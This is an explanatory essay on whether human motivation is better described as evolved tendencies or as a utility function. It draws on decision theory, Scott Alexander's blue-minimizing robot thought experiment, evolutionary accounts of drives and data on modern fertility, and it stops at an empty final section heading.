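# Human motivation as a set of tendencies rather than a utility function

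## What does it mean to say that people have tendencies and not a utility function?

Economists and many philosophers model a person as an agent who ranks possible outcomes and chooses the option expected to lead to the best one. A *utility function* represents this ranking with numbers. On a rival view, people have many separate tendencies, most of which evolved. Each responds to its own cues, and no single ranking of outcomes underlies them all. The two views lead to different predictions about what people will do when circumstances change, and to different judgments of people who act inconsistently.

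Someone smells cooking and walks to the kitchen. In a 2009 comment on *How Not to be Stupid*, a series of posts about decision theory on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, the user cousin_it offered two explanations. Either the person has a circuit that reacts to food smells when hungry, or the person unconsciously ranks possible states of the world using a function with countless terms, including a high weight on finding food when hungry. cousin_it found the circuit far more believable, and asked why anyone would force such an act into a utility function and what guaranteed that a suitable function existed.

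The two explanations differ on what the person would do if there were no smell. A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another that a person acts on by whatever means are available. Someone who prefers being fed to being hungry walks to the kitchen, and if there is no food there, goes to a shop or calls a friend. A *tendency* is a disposition to respond to a kind of cue, and it need not serve any outcome that the person would pursue by other means. If the walk is only a tendency, the smell triggers it, and without the smell the person does nothing else in its place. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. A *utility maximiser* is an agent whose choices all fit one such function, whether or not the agent computes anything.

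In biology, *fitness* is success in leaving copies of one's genes in later generations, through one's own offspring and those of relatives. A *proxy* is something an organism responds to because it was correlated with fitness in its ancestors' environment. For example, the smell of food is a proxy if it attracts people today because ancestors who followed it ate better and left more descendants. A person can follow the smell without thinking about descendants.

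### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

An earlier instalment of *How Not to be Stupid* turns a ranking into numbers by giving two outcomes the same number if the person ranks them equally, and otherwise giving the higher number to the one that ranks higher. With a finite set of outcomes, this works whenever the person can compare any two of them and the comparisons never form a cycle.

Numbers of this kind give only the order of the outcomes, so they can't be used to choose between gambles. Suppose one coin toss leads to an outcome numbered 2 or 4, and another to an outcome numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But the best outcome could be numbered 10 instead of 5 without changing the order, and then the averages would be 3 and 5, making the second toss look better.

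The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by looking at how a person ranks *lotteries*, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Frank Ramsey had made a similar suggestion in 1926. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, illustrate the method with holidays. A traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 75%, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, like those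 of a thermometer, but the relative distances between the options are not.

The value of a lottery L on this scale is its *expected utility*, the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, for some function u, exactly when the person's preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

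- *Completeness*. Of any two lotteries, the person ranks one at least as high as the other.
- *Transitivity*. If B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then C ranks at least as high as A.
- *Continuity*. If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*. If B ranks at least as high as A, this stays so when the same chance of some third lottery replaces part of each.

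The mathematics is sound. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers both the existence of the utility function and its uniqueness up to the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem doesn't show that anybody meets its conditions. Completeness is a demanding condition, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person should have to be able to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Some people say that they would accept no chance of death, however small, for ten dollars, which would violate continuity, though they would presumably cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Many people violate independence in a pair of lottery choices that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. They choose in a way that no expected-utility ranking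 allows and see nothing irrational in it. The theorem doesn't apply to people who violate any of its conditions, so they aren't counterexamples to it.

The theorem also does not imply that anyone calculates utilities. Preferences here are just a person's ranking of lotteries, and the function u is a way of writing that ranking down.

### Description, mechanism and standard

People who argue over whether humans "have" a utility function often confuse three claims: that a utility function describes human choices, that the brain computes or stores one, and that a good chooser ought to follow one.

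In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended the descriptive claim that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", as Starmer recounts in *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (2004). They granted that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. For them, the only test of the claim was whether it predicted the relevant decisions accurately enough, so psychology could neither support nor refute it. But experiments could, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* describes a steady run of results, starting in the mid-1960s, that were difficult for the claim.

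The fact that a utility function describes a person's choices does not show that it produces them. It would also have to be true that a person who can be represented as having certain utilities and degrees of belief really has them, a premise that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the "Reality Condition". Several philosophers reject this premise. Choices that fit the expected-utility pattern can also be represented as those of a person who has incoherent beliefs and fails to maximise expected utility, and the choices alone give no reason to favour the expected-utility representation. Two of the critics, Meacham and Weisberg (2011), conclude in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that representation theorems cannot ground an account of either how people choose or how they should choose.

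Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, says that philosophers usually treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists usually treat them only as a way to represent preferences. He thinks the psychological reading is better for describing people and the economists' reading is better for advising them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists even when the aim is to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires.

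Different arguments support expected utility as a standard for choosing well. Suppose a woman would trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A. After three trades she welcomed, she has what she began with and is poorer. This gives her a reason to make her preferences consistent, but it isn't evidence that they already are. In a 1952 paper, Friedman and Savage nevertheless counted the appeal of the axioms as indirect evidence that people obey them. Starmer objects that a person can sincerely accept a principle as one he would never deliberately break and still break it. Friedman and Savage's inference therefore also requires that people rarely act against principles they accept, which needs its own evidence.

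When asked whether preferences must be free of cycles, a reader of *How Not to be Stupid* answered, "Yes for idealized agents. Not yet convinced about humans."

### The blue-minimizing robot

The essayist Scott Alexander illustrates the doubt about mechanism with a thought experiment in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). A robot with a camera and a laser is programmed to roll forward a fixed distance, sweep the camera across the scene and measure the colour of the image. When the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the blue patch and rolls on. Anyone who watched it would say its goal was to rid the world of blue things. Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the program. The module would reach the same conclusion about itself, because it could observe only the robot's actions.

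Now the robot enters a room with a grey projector that throws a blue hologram into the air five metres in front of it. The camera passes over the projector without triggering the laser, then reaches the hologram, and the laser fires to no effect. The same thing happens on every visit. A machine whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue would shoot the projector. Teaching the intelligent module how holograms work changes nothing, because the program that controls the laser doesn't use the module's knowledge.

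Next someone fits a lens over the camera that makes blue things look yellow and yellow things look blue. The robot does not resist the lens or correct for it afterwards, so it shoots yellow objects. The intelligent module can see this, and if it had come to think of itself as committed to fighting blue, it might feel horror and shame and wonder why it had lost its willpower.

Alexander argues that the basic error was calling the robot a blue-minimizer at all. He grants some truth to other diagnoses the robot might hear: that it never cared about blue and only wanted status, that it contains two agents with opposed aims who should strike a bargain, or that it must learn techniques for staying focused. One could rescue the "blue-minimizer" description by adding clauses (minimise whatever the present visual system registers as blue, except for holograms), but he compares this to overfitting,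 where a curve is bent to pass through every data point until it predicts nothing new. Perhaps the Department of Homeland Security built the robot to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. In that case, the goal was the department's rather than the robot's. Blue was a proxy for the enemy that worked as long as the enemy wore blue and had no hologram projectors, much as an organism's proxies work while its surroundings stay the same.

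A utility maximiser could behave the same way as the robot, however. In a comment beneath the post, Wei Dai described one that represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It fires at holograms too, because its model of the world doesn't include projectors. Behaviour in the hologram room therefore doesn't show whether a robot has no goal or has a goal and a bad model of the world. To distinguish the two, one would have to offer the robot another way to get rid of blue that the grid could represent and that didn't involve shooting.

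### Buttons

Later in the same series, Alexander proposed a roughly similar test for people. In his example, a man on a diet feels a pull towards a cookie in front of him. The cookie is then replaced with a red button that would teleport one from the shop straight into his stomach. Alexander says he himself would feel no urge to press it. He would gladly press a green button that removed his urge for cookies, even though he would then eat fewer of them. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot it, he would not be upset later about missing it. The pull depends on the cookie being there, and Alexander concludes that it is an urge rather than a preference.

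A small boy's wish to be an astronaut, by contrast, behaves to some degree like a real preference, because it holds steady while the means change. He would press a button that made him an astronaut. He would avoid a button that removed the wish, since without it he would never get to space. If someone distracted him until the deadline for astronaut school had passed, he would be angry when he found out.

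The red button is not quite a fair test of this intuitive contrast. It puts a cookie in the stomach without the person tasting it, so a man who ranked the taste of cookies very highly would not press it either. It is much harder to guess what dieters would do with a button that also supplied the taste.

The green button also has a weakness, which a commenter illustrated with the desire to browse an entertaining website. The night before a job interview, the desire is a distraction that a person might want to delete. After the interview, it is a harmless way to unwind. Willingness to delete a desire may therefore depend on how badly it clashes with current plans, and be little evidence of whether it is a preference. Anger is also a doubtful sign of a preference, since a perfectly consistent maximiser could lose what it valued without any emotion. Alexander's test is strongest when it relies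 on behaviour, as when the man makes no effort to get the cookie back once it is gone and forgotten. But even this behaviour is imagined, because the buttons don't exist.

### The case for tendencies, and the replies

In a LessWrong thread, cousin_it argued that ordinary life doesn't look like the behaviour of a utility maximiser. People don't add up the value of everything they care about, just as a car doesn't add its speedometer reading to its fuel gauge reading. If they did, each donor would give as much as possible to the single best charity, and nobody would play chess while they could spend that hour relieving hunger somewhere. People mostly repeat the same routines every day, and if that serves a goal, the goal must be a strange one. To predict human behaviour, cousin_it advised talking about people's tendencies rather than their goals.

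cousin_it accepted that incentives work and that a utility model fits many local areas of life well, but with "different utilities in different situations" rather than one function that belongs to the person. cousin_it also accepted that people choose rationally, though rarely, and held that in a typical day a person makes at most one properly optimised decision and thousands driven by tendencies.

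The main opponent in the thread first objected that the charity argument rules out only one utility function, that of someone who cares only about the good their money does. A donor may also want to show others what he cares about, or to feel a glow when famine or pandas are in the news, so giving $500 each to Oxfam and the WWF may give him more of what he wants than giving $1,000 to either. The objection is logically sound, and cousin_it conceded that the argument had not proved the absence of a utility function. The opponent conceded in turn that a theory begins to look unfalsifiable if its defenders can always find another function. Some function will fit any behaviour if one may describe the outcomes freely. Both also more or less agreed that the brain contains no table assigning numbers to states of the world. The opponent's considered view was the looser one that brains evaluate possible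 futures, favour some of them, and lean towards actions that lead there.

The opponent's more damaging reply returned to the kitchen example. Some people who smell the cooking shut the door or go for a walk because they don't want to be fat next year. The opponent himself had lost weight by arranging his surroundings to reduce temptation. A circuit that reacts to food smells does not explain this behavior, because the person acts against the cue, in advance, and by several different means. cousin_it answered that people follow the smell far more often than they flee it, even among those who say they want to be thin. That is a fair point about frequency, but anyone who does shut the kitchen door for the sake of next year's weight still has at least one preference in the full sense.

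The remaining reply was that weighing every choice would be a foolish use of the day, so a person with limited time and brainpower does well to rely on rules of thumb. On this account, a sensible maximiser would also make thousands of decisions without deliberating. The opponent compared this to a chess program on a slow computer, which plays imperfect moves but is still best predicted by supposing that it is trying to win. Expected utility as a standard does allow for this. An encyclopedia article also titled *Decision Theory* explains that the standard is a way to judge the results of a method of deciding, and that agents can meet it without using it as their method or even having the concept.

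How widely the reply applies depends on what people do when a rule stops working. A shopper who always buys the same brand will drop the habit when the brand goes bad, because the habit served an end that she has and can pursue in other ways. The dieter still feels pulled towards the cookie even though he knows that eating it defeats his purpose, just as the robot's laser still fires when the module knows all about holograms. Eating sweet food on sight was arguably a good rule for ancestors who were often short of food, but it served survival and reproduction, and the dieter may want neither from a cookie. His relation to those ends is roughly the robot's relation to the aims of the Department of Homeland Security.

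## Why did natural selection produce drives and not a wish to reproduce?

A trait spreads by natural selection only if it helps pass genes on to later generations, so it can seem odd that people don't simply want to pass on their genes. An animal that cared only about its fitness, and knew how to increase it, would eat only when eating led to more descendants. People instead have *drives*, which are evolved tendencies prompted by a bodily or emotional signal, such as hunger, lust and fear.

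In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides look for the reason in evolutionary history, and call present conditions "irrelevant" to the way organisms are now built. An *adaptation* is a feature that spread because it helped the ancestors who had it to reproduce. When an animal behaves adaptively today, other than by luck, it does so because past selection shaped its adaptations and its surroundings still resemble the past in the ways those adaptations depend on. On this view organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness, although executing adaptations in a familiar environment may come close to maximising it.

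Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, popularised the idea that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), using the example of taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, people needed sugar and fat, which were scarce. Taste buds are sensors connected to learning circuits, so eating something sweet makes a person want more food like it. In a rich country today, the wish for chocolate leads to eating it, then to getting fat, having fewer dates and having fewer children. Taste buds still work as they always did, though the effect on reproduction is now the opposite of the one that shaped them. Yudkowsky compares them to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to turn a flat-head screw because its purpose was only ever in the designer's mind. Taste buds had no designer and exist because a long line of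 ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and had children.

Biologists distinguish two ways of explaining why someone eats chocolate. A *proximate* explanation describes the mechanism at work now: she tastes sugar, likes it and wants more. An *ultimate* explanation describes how the mechanism came to exist: ancestors who had it left more descendants than those who lacked it. An ultimate explanation is not a secret motive, though the two are easy to confuse. Selection explains why fathers care about their children, but that doesn't mean a father who sits up with a sick child is doing it, even unconsciously, for the sake of his genes.

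### Why selection did not install the aim itself

Taste buds show that people don't aim at fitness, but they don't explain why. Yudkowsky takes up that question in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). A creature that valued only reproduction would still eat if it knew that starving animals don't reproduce. By similar reasoning, it would explore its surroundings without any innate curiosity. It would stop eating fatty food if it learned that such food had become harmful, and it would never invent condoms.

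Yudkowsky explains this by the order in which things evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. Early animals couldn't foresee that a youngster who ate fat in autumn would survive the winter, but they didn't need to, because eating fat was immediately rewarding. When human ancestors later began to reason more generally, they reasoned about how to get what they already found rewarding. This took a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around an explicit aim of reproducing. Such an aim would also have been hard to pursue, because biologists worked out the concept of inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century, and someone who tried to maximise it without understanding alliances, signalling and much else would do badly.

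This evolutionary history is consistent with people having preferences as well as tendencies. Someone who fetches a ladder to reach the apples she likes has a preference, and the drive explains why that preference is for apples rather than descendants. The history doesn't establish whether everything people find rewarding fits into one ranking.

The argument also suggests that drives might be temporary. Yudkowsky speculates that another billion years of selection could produce creatures that care only about fitness. Several economists think drives would be useful even if selection had had all the time it needed, as long as organisms have imperfect information.

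### Too few births to learn from

A forager who wanted only surviving children and moved to a valley full of unfamiliar plants would have to find out which plants helped. The only results bearing directly on her aim would be whether her own children lived or died. The economist Arthur Robson saw this as a small-sample problem. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, summarise his argument that people who attach utility only to descendants learn badly, and that attaching utility to intermediate goals, such as eating certain nutrients, reduces the problem.

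Suppose one plant raises a child's chance of survival from 50% to 55%. A conventional statistical test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, would need the following number of births in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

That is roughly 1,600 children who eat the plant and 1,600 who don't. A parent could accept weaker evidence than scientists require and choose whichever diet did better, but she would still often choose wrong. If she has ten children and raises five on each diet, the better diet comes out ahead only 44% of the time, the worse one comes out ahead 32% of the time, and otherwise they tie. She also has no more children to feed by the time she gets the result.

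Selection can act on the same difference because it works across a whole population over many generations. If a gene variant makes its carriers like the plant, and 55% of their children survive instead of 50%, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a tenth each generation. If every child inherited one parent's variant, a variant that started in one person in a thousand would reach half the population in about 73 generations, or less than two thousand years. Its carriers would be born liking the plant, even though no parent's experience could have justified that preference.

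An inherited taste also makes individual learning faster. Someone who likes sugar and fat can discover within days which nearby plants contain them. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) write that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good, but only the individual can know where the food is. A person who values food for itself and chooses using local information draws on both. The slides for a 2012 talk with the same title compare selection to an employer who chooses an agent's utility function and then leaves the decisions to the agent. According to the slides, this implies that people will sacrifice offspring for other goods.

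Robson (2001) goes further in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, arguing that selection would favour something like a utility function. He considers a *bandit problem*, in which someone chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. He shows that if individuals' utility reflects the rate at which outcomes produce expected offspring, they can adapt quickly to any unknown distribution of payoffs with a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that did best under every distribution would implicitly use this utility function.

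Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the converse gives a reason to expect real organisms to choose as if they had a utility function. But it applies only to rules that do best under every possible distribution, and human ancestors met only some of those distributions. A cruder set of tendencies might have served them equally well. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other recent evolutionary theory, and that taking them seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

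### Liking as a correction for bad judgement

Samuelson and Swinkels explain drives by errors of judgement. In their model, an agent can accept an option, such as eating some food, or reject it. The agent succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent has only noisy signals about p and q and must interpret all of them by the same rule, because selection can't supply the right background knowledge for every situation. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Accepting may also have a utility of its own, y. The agent accepts if y + δ > 0, where δ is its estimate of p − q.

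If y is zero, the agent eats only because it believes that eating will help it survive. If y is positive, it likes eating. Writing Δ for the true value of p − q, Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y for fitness satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

This means the agent should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. An agent that interpreted its signals perfectly would need no liking for food, and it would do strictly better caring only about descendants than also caring about food and sex. But if its estimates are wrong in the close cases, a liking or a dislike can correct them.

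One of their examples shows how a liking for food can partly make up for ignorance. Suppose a forager knows her exact chance of success if she eats, and this chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she doesn't eat, her true chance is always one third, but her estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1, which she trusts. When she thinks the two choices are equally good, eating is actually better by one sixth on average, and the best value of y, her liking for food, is one third. These numbers imply that she succeeds 50% of the time with no liking for food and about 52.5% of the time with the best one. If she knew her true chance without food, she would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the liking recovers a little under half of the success she loses through ignorance.

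In this one situation, selection could have made the liking unnecessary by giving her a different rule for interpreting signals, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that no single rule could do so across many situations with different values of q. They also argue that tastes are much easier for selection to adjust than knowledge. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour the strength of liking that works best, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy children. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take far more trial and error. Similarly, selection can easily strengthen sexual urges, but it could hardly produce people who are born knowing that about 2% of random sexual encounters lead to a birth.

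On this account, the strength of a drive need not match the importance of the behaviour it produces. For example, people who like sex and know what leads to it don't need a separate liking for courtship. But a drive can be almost irresistible where a person's own judgement is nearly worthless. Hardly anyone can go more than a few seconds without blinking, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because people are unlikely ever to have reliable information that they shouldn't blink.

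The model also suggests why the dieter's pull towards a cookie depends on the cookie being there. An ancestor might find steak in front of him or might have to hunt for it. His beliefs about the dangers of a hunt are fairly reliable, because he can observe how the game is moving this year. His belief that food is plentiful enough to skip this steak is much less reliable, because many good years don't rule out a famine next year. A strong liking for steak would send him on reckless hunts, while a weak one would let him pass up the steak in front of him. The model's solution is a moderate liking combined with discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten. The same combination makes cashews harder to resist on the table than in the pantry.

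Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this would have helped people in the environment where it evolved, so it is neither an evolutionary error nor merely a result of modern conditions. But the agent no longer has a classical utility function, because the value of not eating depends on what else is in sight. Their result has limited bearing on the debate between tendencies and utility functions. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility given its beliefs, so the model can explain what people value but can't show that they maximise anything. They also didn't measure how badly human ancestors judged the dangers of hunger, so they show only that selection could have favoured such drives for this reason.

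### Satisfaction that fades

Drives also seem to respond more to changes than to levels. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) considers evidence that utility is *hedonic* (people feel it as pleasure) and *adaptive* (it adjusts to circumstances). In 2007, Luis Rayo and Gary Becker also examined why satisfaction is relative and fades. One explanation is based on the premises that feelings have a limited range and that people can't distinguish between feelings of almost equal strength.

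Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 100 and nobody notices a difference of less than one point. If this scale had to cover harvests from nothing to 1,000 kilos, a field that yielded 50 kilos and one that yielded 55 would differ by half a point, and a farmer would feel no difference between them. If the scale covered only harvests up to 100 kilos, the fields would differ by five points, and she would choose the better one. But when she moves to richer land, the scale has to move too, and a harvest that once delighted her feels ordinary. Her neighbours' harvests are also evidence of what the land can yield, so her satisfaction may come to depend on how well they do.

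The conclusion depends on two premises, both of which are plausible. It creates less trouble for a utility function than it may seem to, because the farmer's ranking of harvests doesn't change. She ranks 55 kilos above 50 before and after the move, even though both give her less pleasure afterwards, which makes her feelings a poor measure of utility.

### Grief for imagined children

A study of grief gives evidence on whether feelings today follow past conditions or current ones. Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989), in *Human Grief*, asked Canadians to imagine that two sons or two daughters of different ages had died, and to judge which death would cause a parent more grief. They used the answers to calculate a grief score for each of ten ages, from one day to fifty years, and compared the scores with *reproductive value*, roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still expect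 to have. Reproductive value rises during childhood, because a ten-year-old has already survived dangers that a newborn still faces, and falls as the childbearing years pass.

The grief scores had a correlation of 0.64 with reproductive value in British Columbia and 0.92 with reproductive value among women of the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. Yudkowsky, who gives these figures in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, thinks they clearly illustrate how people execute adaptations. If parents were calculating reproductive value, even unconsciously, their grief should follow the Canadian figures, but it seems to follow the conditions in which the feeling evolved.

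The study is too small to support so much. Accounts of it give different numbers of participants, 221 and 436, but the correlations compare only ten ages. If those ages were independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.69 to 0.98 for the !Kung correlation and from about 0.02 to 0.90 for the Canadian one. These intervals show how imprecise a correlation based on ten points is, though they don't directly test the difference between the two correlations, since both use the same grief scores. The ages also aren't really independent, because grief and reproductive value both change smoothly with age. Two smooth curves that rise and then fall will often correlate strongly whatever their causes.

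Much of the result also has a simpler explanation. A newborn has almost as much reproductive value as a ten-year-old where few children die, but much less where many do. The !Kung figures will therefore fit better whenever people expect a ten-year-old's death to cause far more grief than a newborn's, and people might expect this simply because the parents have had ten years to become attached to the child. Growing attachment can't explain the whole result, because expected grief declines for grown-up children, but the study doesn't separate it from an effect of ancestral death rates. The !Kung are also a single people, and their birth and death rates may not be typical of human ancestors.

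Crawford and colleagues measured imagined grief, but this is less of a problem than it may seem. Yudkowsky points out that parents protect a child because they fear losing it, and grief after a death comes too late to help. Actual grief may need a different explanation, since *Child mortality and parental grief* (2020) stresses that it greatly reduces the griever's own fitness. Littlefield and Rushton studied it directly in 263 bereaved parents in *When a child dies* (1986). Crawford and colleagues' result gives only modest support to Tooby and Cosmides' view, though it is what they would expect, and a better fit with the Canadian figures would have counted against them.

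### The case for fitness maximisation

Many biologists get good results by assuming that animals behave in ways that maximise their fitness, which Tooby and Cosmides deny. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits an animal's surroundings, work out which behaviour would maximise fitness and then check whether animals behave that way. In the 1980s, the biologist Alan Grafen called the assumption behind this method the *phenotypic gambit*. Researchers ignore the details of inheritance and suppose that the best available behaviour has been able to spread, as if offspring always inherited their parents' behaviour. The calculation about the nourishing plant relied on the same simplification. It is a gamble because the genetics may prevent the best behaviour from spreading. When the assumption holds, researchers can predict behaviour without knowing anything about the genes or brain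 circuits that produce it.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny writes that human behavioural ecology treats people, too, as maximisers of fitness rather than utility. The field has had successes with foraging peoples. Anthropologists who recorded the working hours and food of the Aché, a foraging people in South America, found that the Aché came close to getting the most food for their effort.

A defender of this approach can also say that organisms maximise fitness by executing adaptations, just as a chess program plays to win by executing instructions, and that organisms sometimes fail to reproduce because their adaptations don't suit their surroundings. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a proximate explanation refutes an ultimate one, but it doesn't explain the behaviour of people who understand what they are doing. A chess program wouldn't play a move that it had calculated would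 lose if it had a better one, but a man can have a vasectomy knowing that it will stop him from fathering children.

The same disagreement divided researchers who study human evolution. The biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist William Irons expected people's behaviour to promote their reproductive success in both living and ancestral societies. The anthropologist Donald Symons objected that counting people's children reveals little about what their minds evolved to do. Cosmides and Tooby agree with Symons that measuring reproductive success in modern environments doesn't test evolutionary hypotheses. This follows from their theory but makes it harder to test. Nobody can observe the ancestral environment, so if birth rates can't be evidence against a hypothesis about an adaptation, the hypothesis has to make some other prediction that could turn out false, as the one in the grief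 study did.

For a forager living much as her ancestors did, fitness maximisation and adaptation execution usually predict the same behaviour, and fitness maximisation is often easier to use because it requires no knowledge of her drives. Their predictions differ when a cue no longer goes with the result that once made it useful. A fitness maximiser with plenty of food and money would use them to have more descendants. Someone executing adaptations might enjoy the food, have sex with contraception, love her two children and want no more. Behavioural ecologists can reply that two well-provided children may leave more descendants than six poor ones, which can be tested by counting people's grandchildren.

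## How far does modern human behaviour fall short of maximising reproduction?

Demographers measure childbearing by the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a given year's birth rate for each age. In South Korea in 2025, there were 21.2 births per 1,000 women aged 25 to 29, 73.1 per 1,000 aged 30 to 34, and 52.1 per 1,000 aged 35 to 39. A woman who spent five years in each group at those rates would have 0.73 children. Births at other ages bring the total to 0.80, the national rate reported in The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026).

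The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Without migration, a population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself, because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculate that the world may have dropped below replacement in 2026, with a rate of at most 2.19 compared with the 2.20 or so needed. They grant that so small a gap could be measurement error, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. Very low fertility is no longer limited to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.51 in Mexico.

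A low birth rate alone doesn't prove that people are failing to maximise their fitness. Better evidence is whether people with more resources have more children, and whether people with more children end up with more descendants.

### Vining's problem

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining tested human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection, by asking whether wealthier people have more children. He reviewed evidence from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, more success or higher test scores tended to have fewer children. The only exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising fertility. Sociobiologists had most often cited this group to support their theory.

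Later research still finds this pattern, but not everywhere. In small-scale societies, wealth and status often go with more children, while results from societies with modern markets are mixed and often negative, according to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*. Some of the negative results may come from pooling people from very different places. Suppose poor women average three children in the countryside and one in town, while rich women average four and two. Wealth goes with an extra child in both places. But if four fifths of the rich women live in town and four fifths of the poor women live in the countryside, the rich average 2.4 children overall and the poor 2.6.

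Something like this may happen in Mongolia. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* shows that, among women past childbearing age, those in towns have the fewest children, but wealthier women have more in every region. Pooling can't explain every case. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of older Chilean women, controls for region and still finds that women of higher social position have fewer children.

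The difference in fertility between rich and poor may now be shrinking. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that poorer countries and poorer, less educated women account for most of the recent fall in fertility. This would weaken Vining's inverse relationship, but it wouldn't help the case for fitness maximisation, because the rich would still have small families and the poor would have them too.

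### Fewer children, more grandchildren?

Behavioural ecologists defend fitness maximisation by arguing that a smaller family may leave more descendants. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, writes that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world. If a couple has *n* children, and each of them has *g*(*n*) children, the number of grandchildren is

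G = n × g(n)

Suppose that every additional child leaves less food, land or attention for the others, so that each child in a family of n children goes on to have g(n) = 2.4 − 0.3n children on average. A couple would then have the most grandchildren, 4.8 on average, by having four children. With either two or six children, they would have 3.6.

*When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) found evidence of such a trade-off in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, using church registers that covered three generations. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* gives reasons to expect a sharper trade-off today. Children no longer help produce the family's food, relatives are less available to look after them, and skilled work requires long schooling.

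A longer-term version of the defence is that small families may produce fewer grandchildren but eventually have more descendants than large families. If parents pass on enough wealth, and their descendants keep it, later generations could use it to have more children. Mathematical models show that this is possible. But *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* points out that much of the early work was theoretical and didn't examine what people in industrial societies did.

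The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan agrees that parents limit their families so that they can invest more in each child, but doubts that this maximises fitness. He argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status and to weigh these against having more children. This worked for their ancestors because children were more likely to survive and reproduce if their family was rich or respected. Now almost all children survive and few people are too poor to have any, yet parents still compete for wealth and status. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) conclude that people have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness. If so, status, like sweetness, is a proxy that no longer works.

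Both accounts predict that children from small families will be better educated and richer. They disagree about whether those children will leave more descendants.

### Counting descendants

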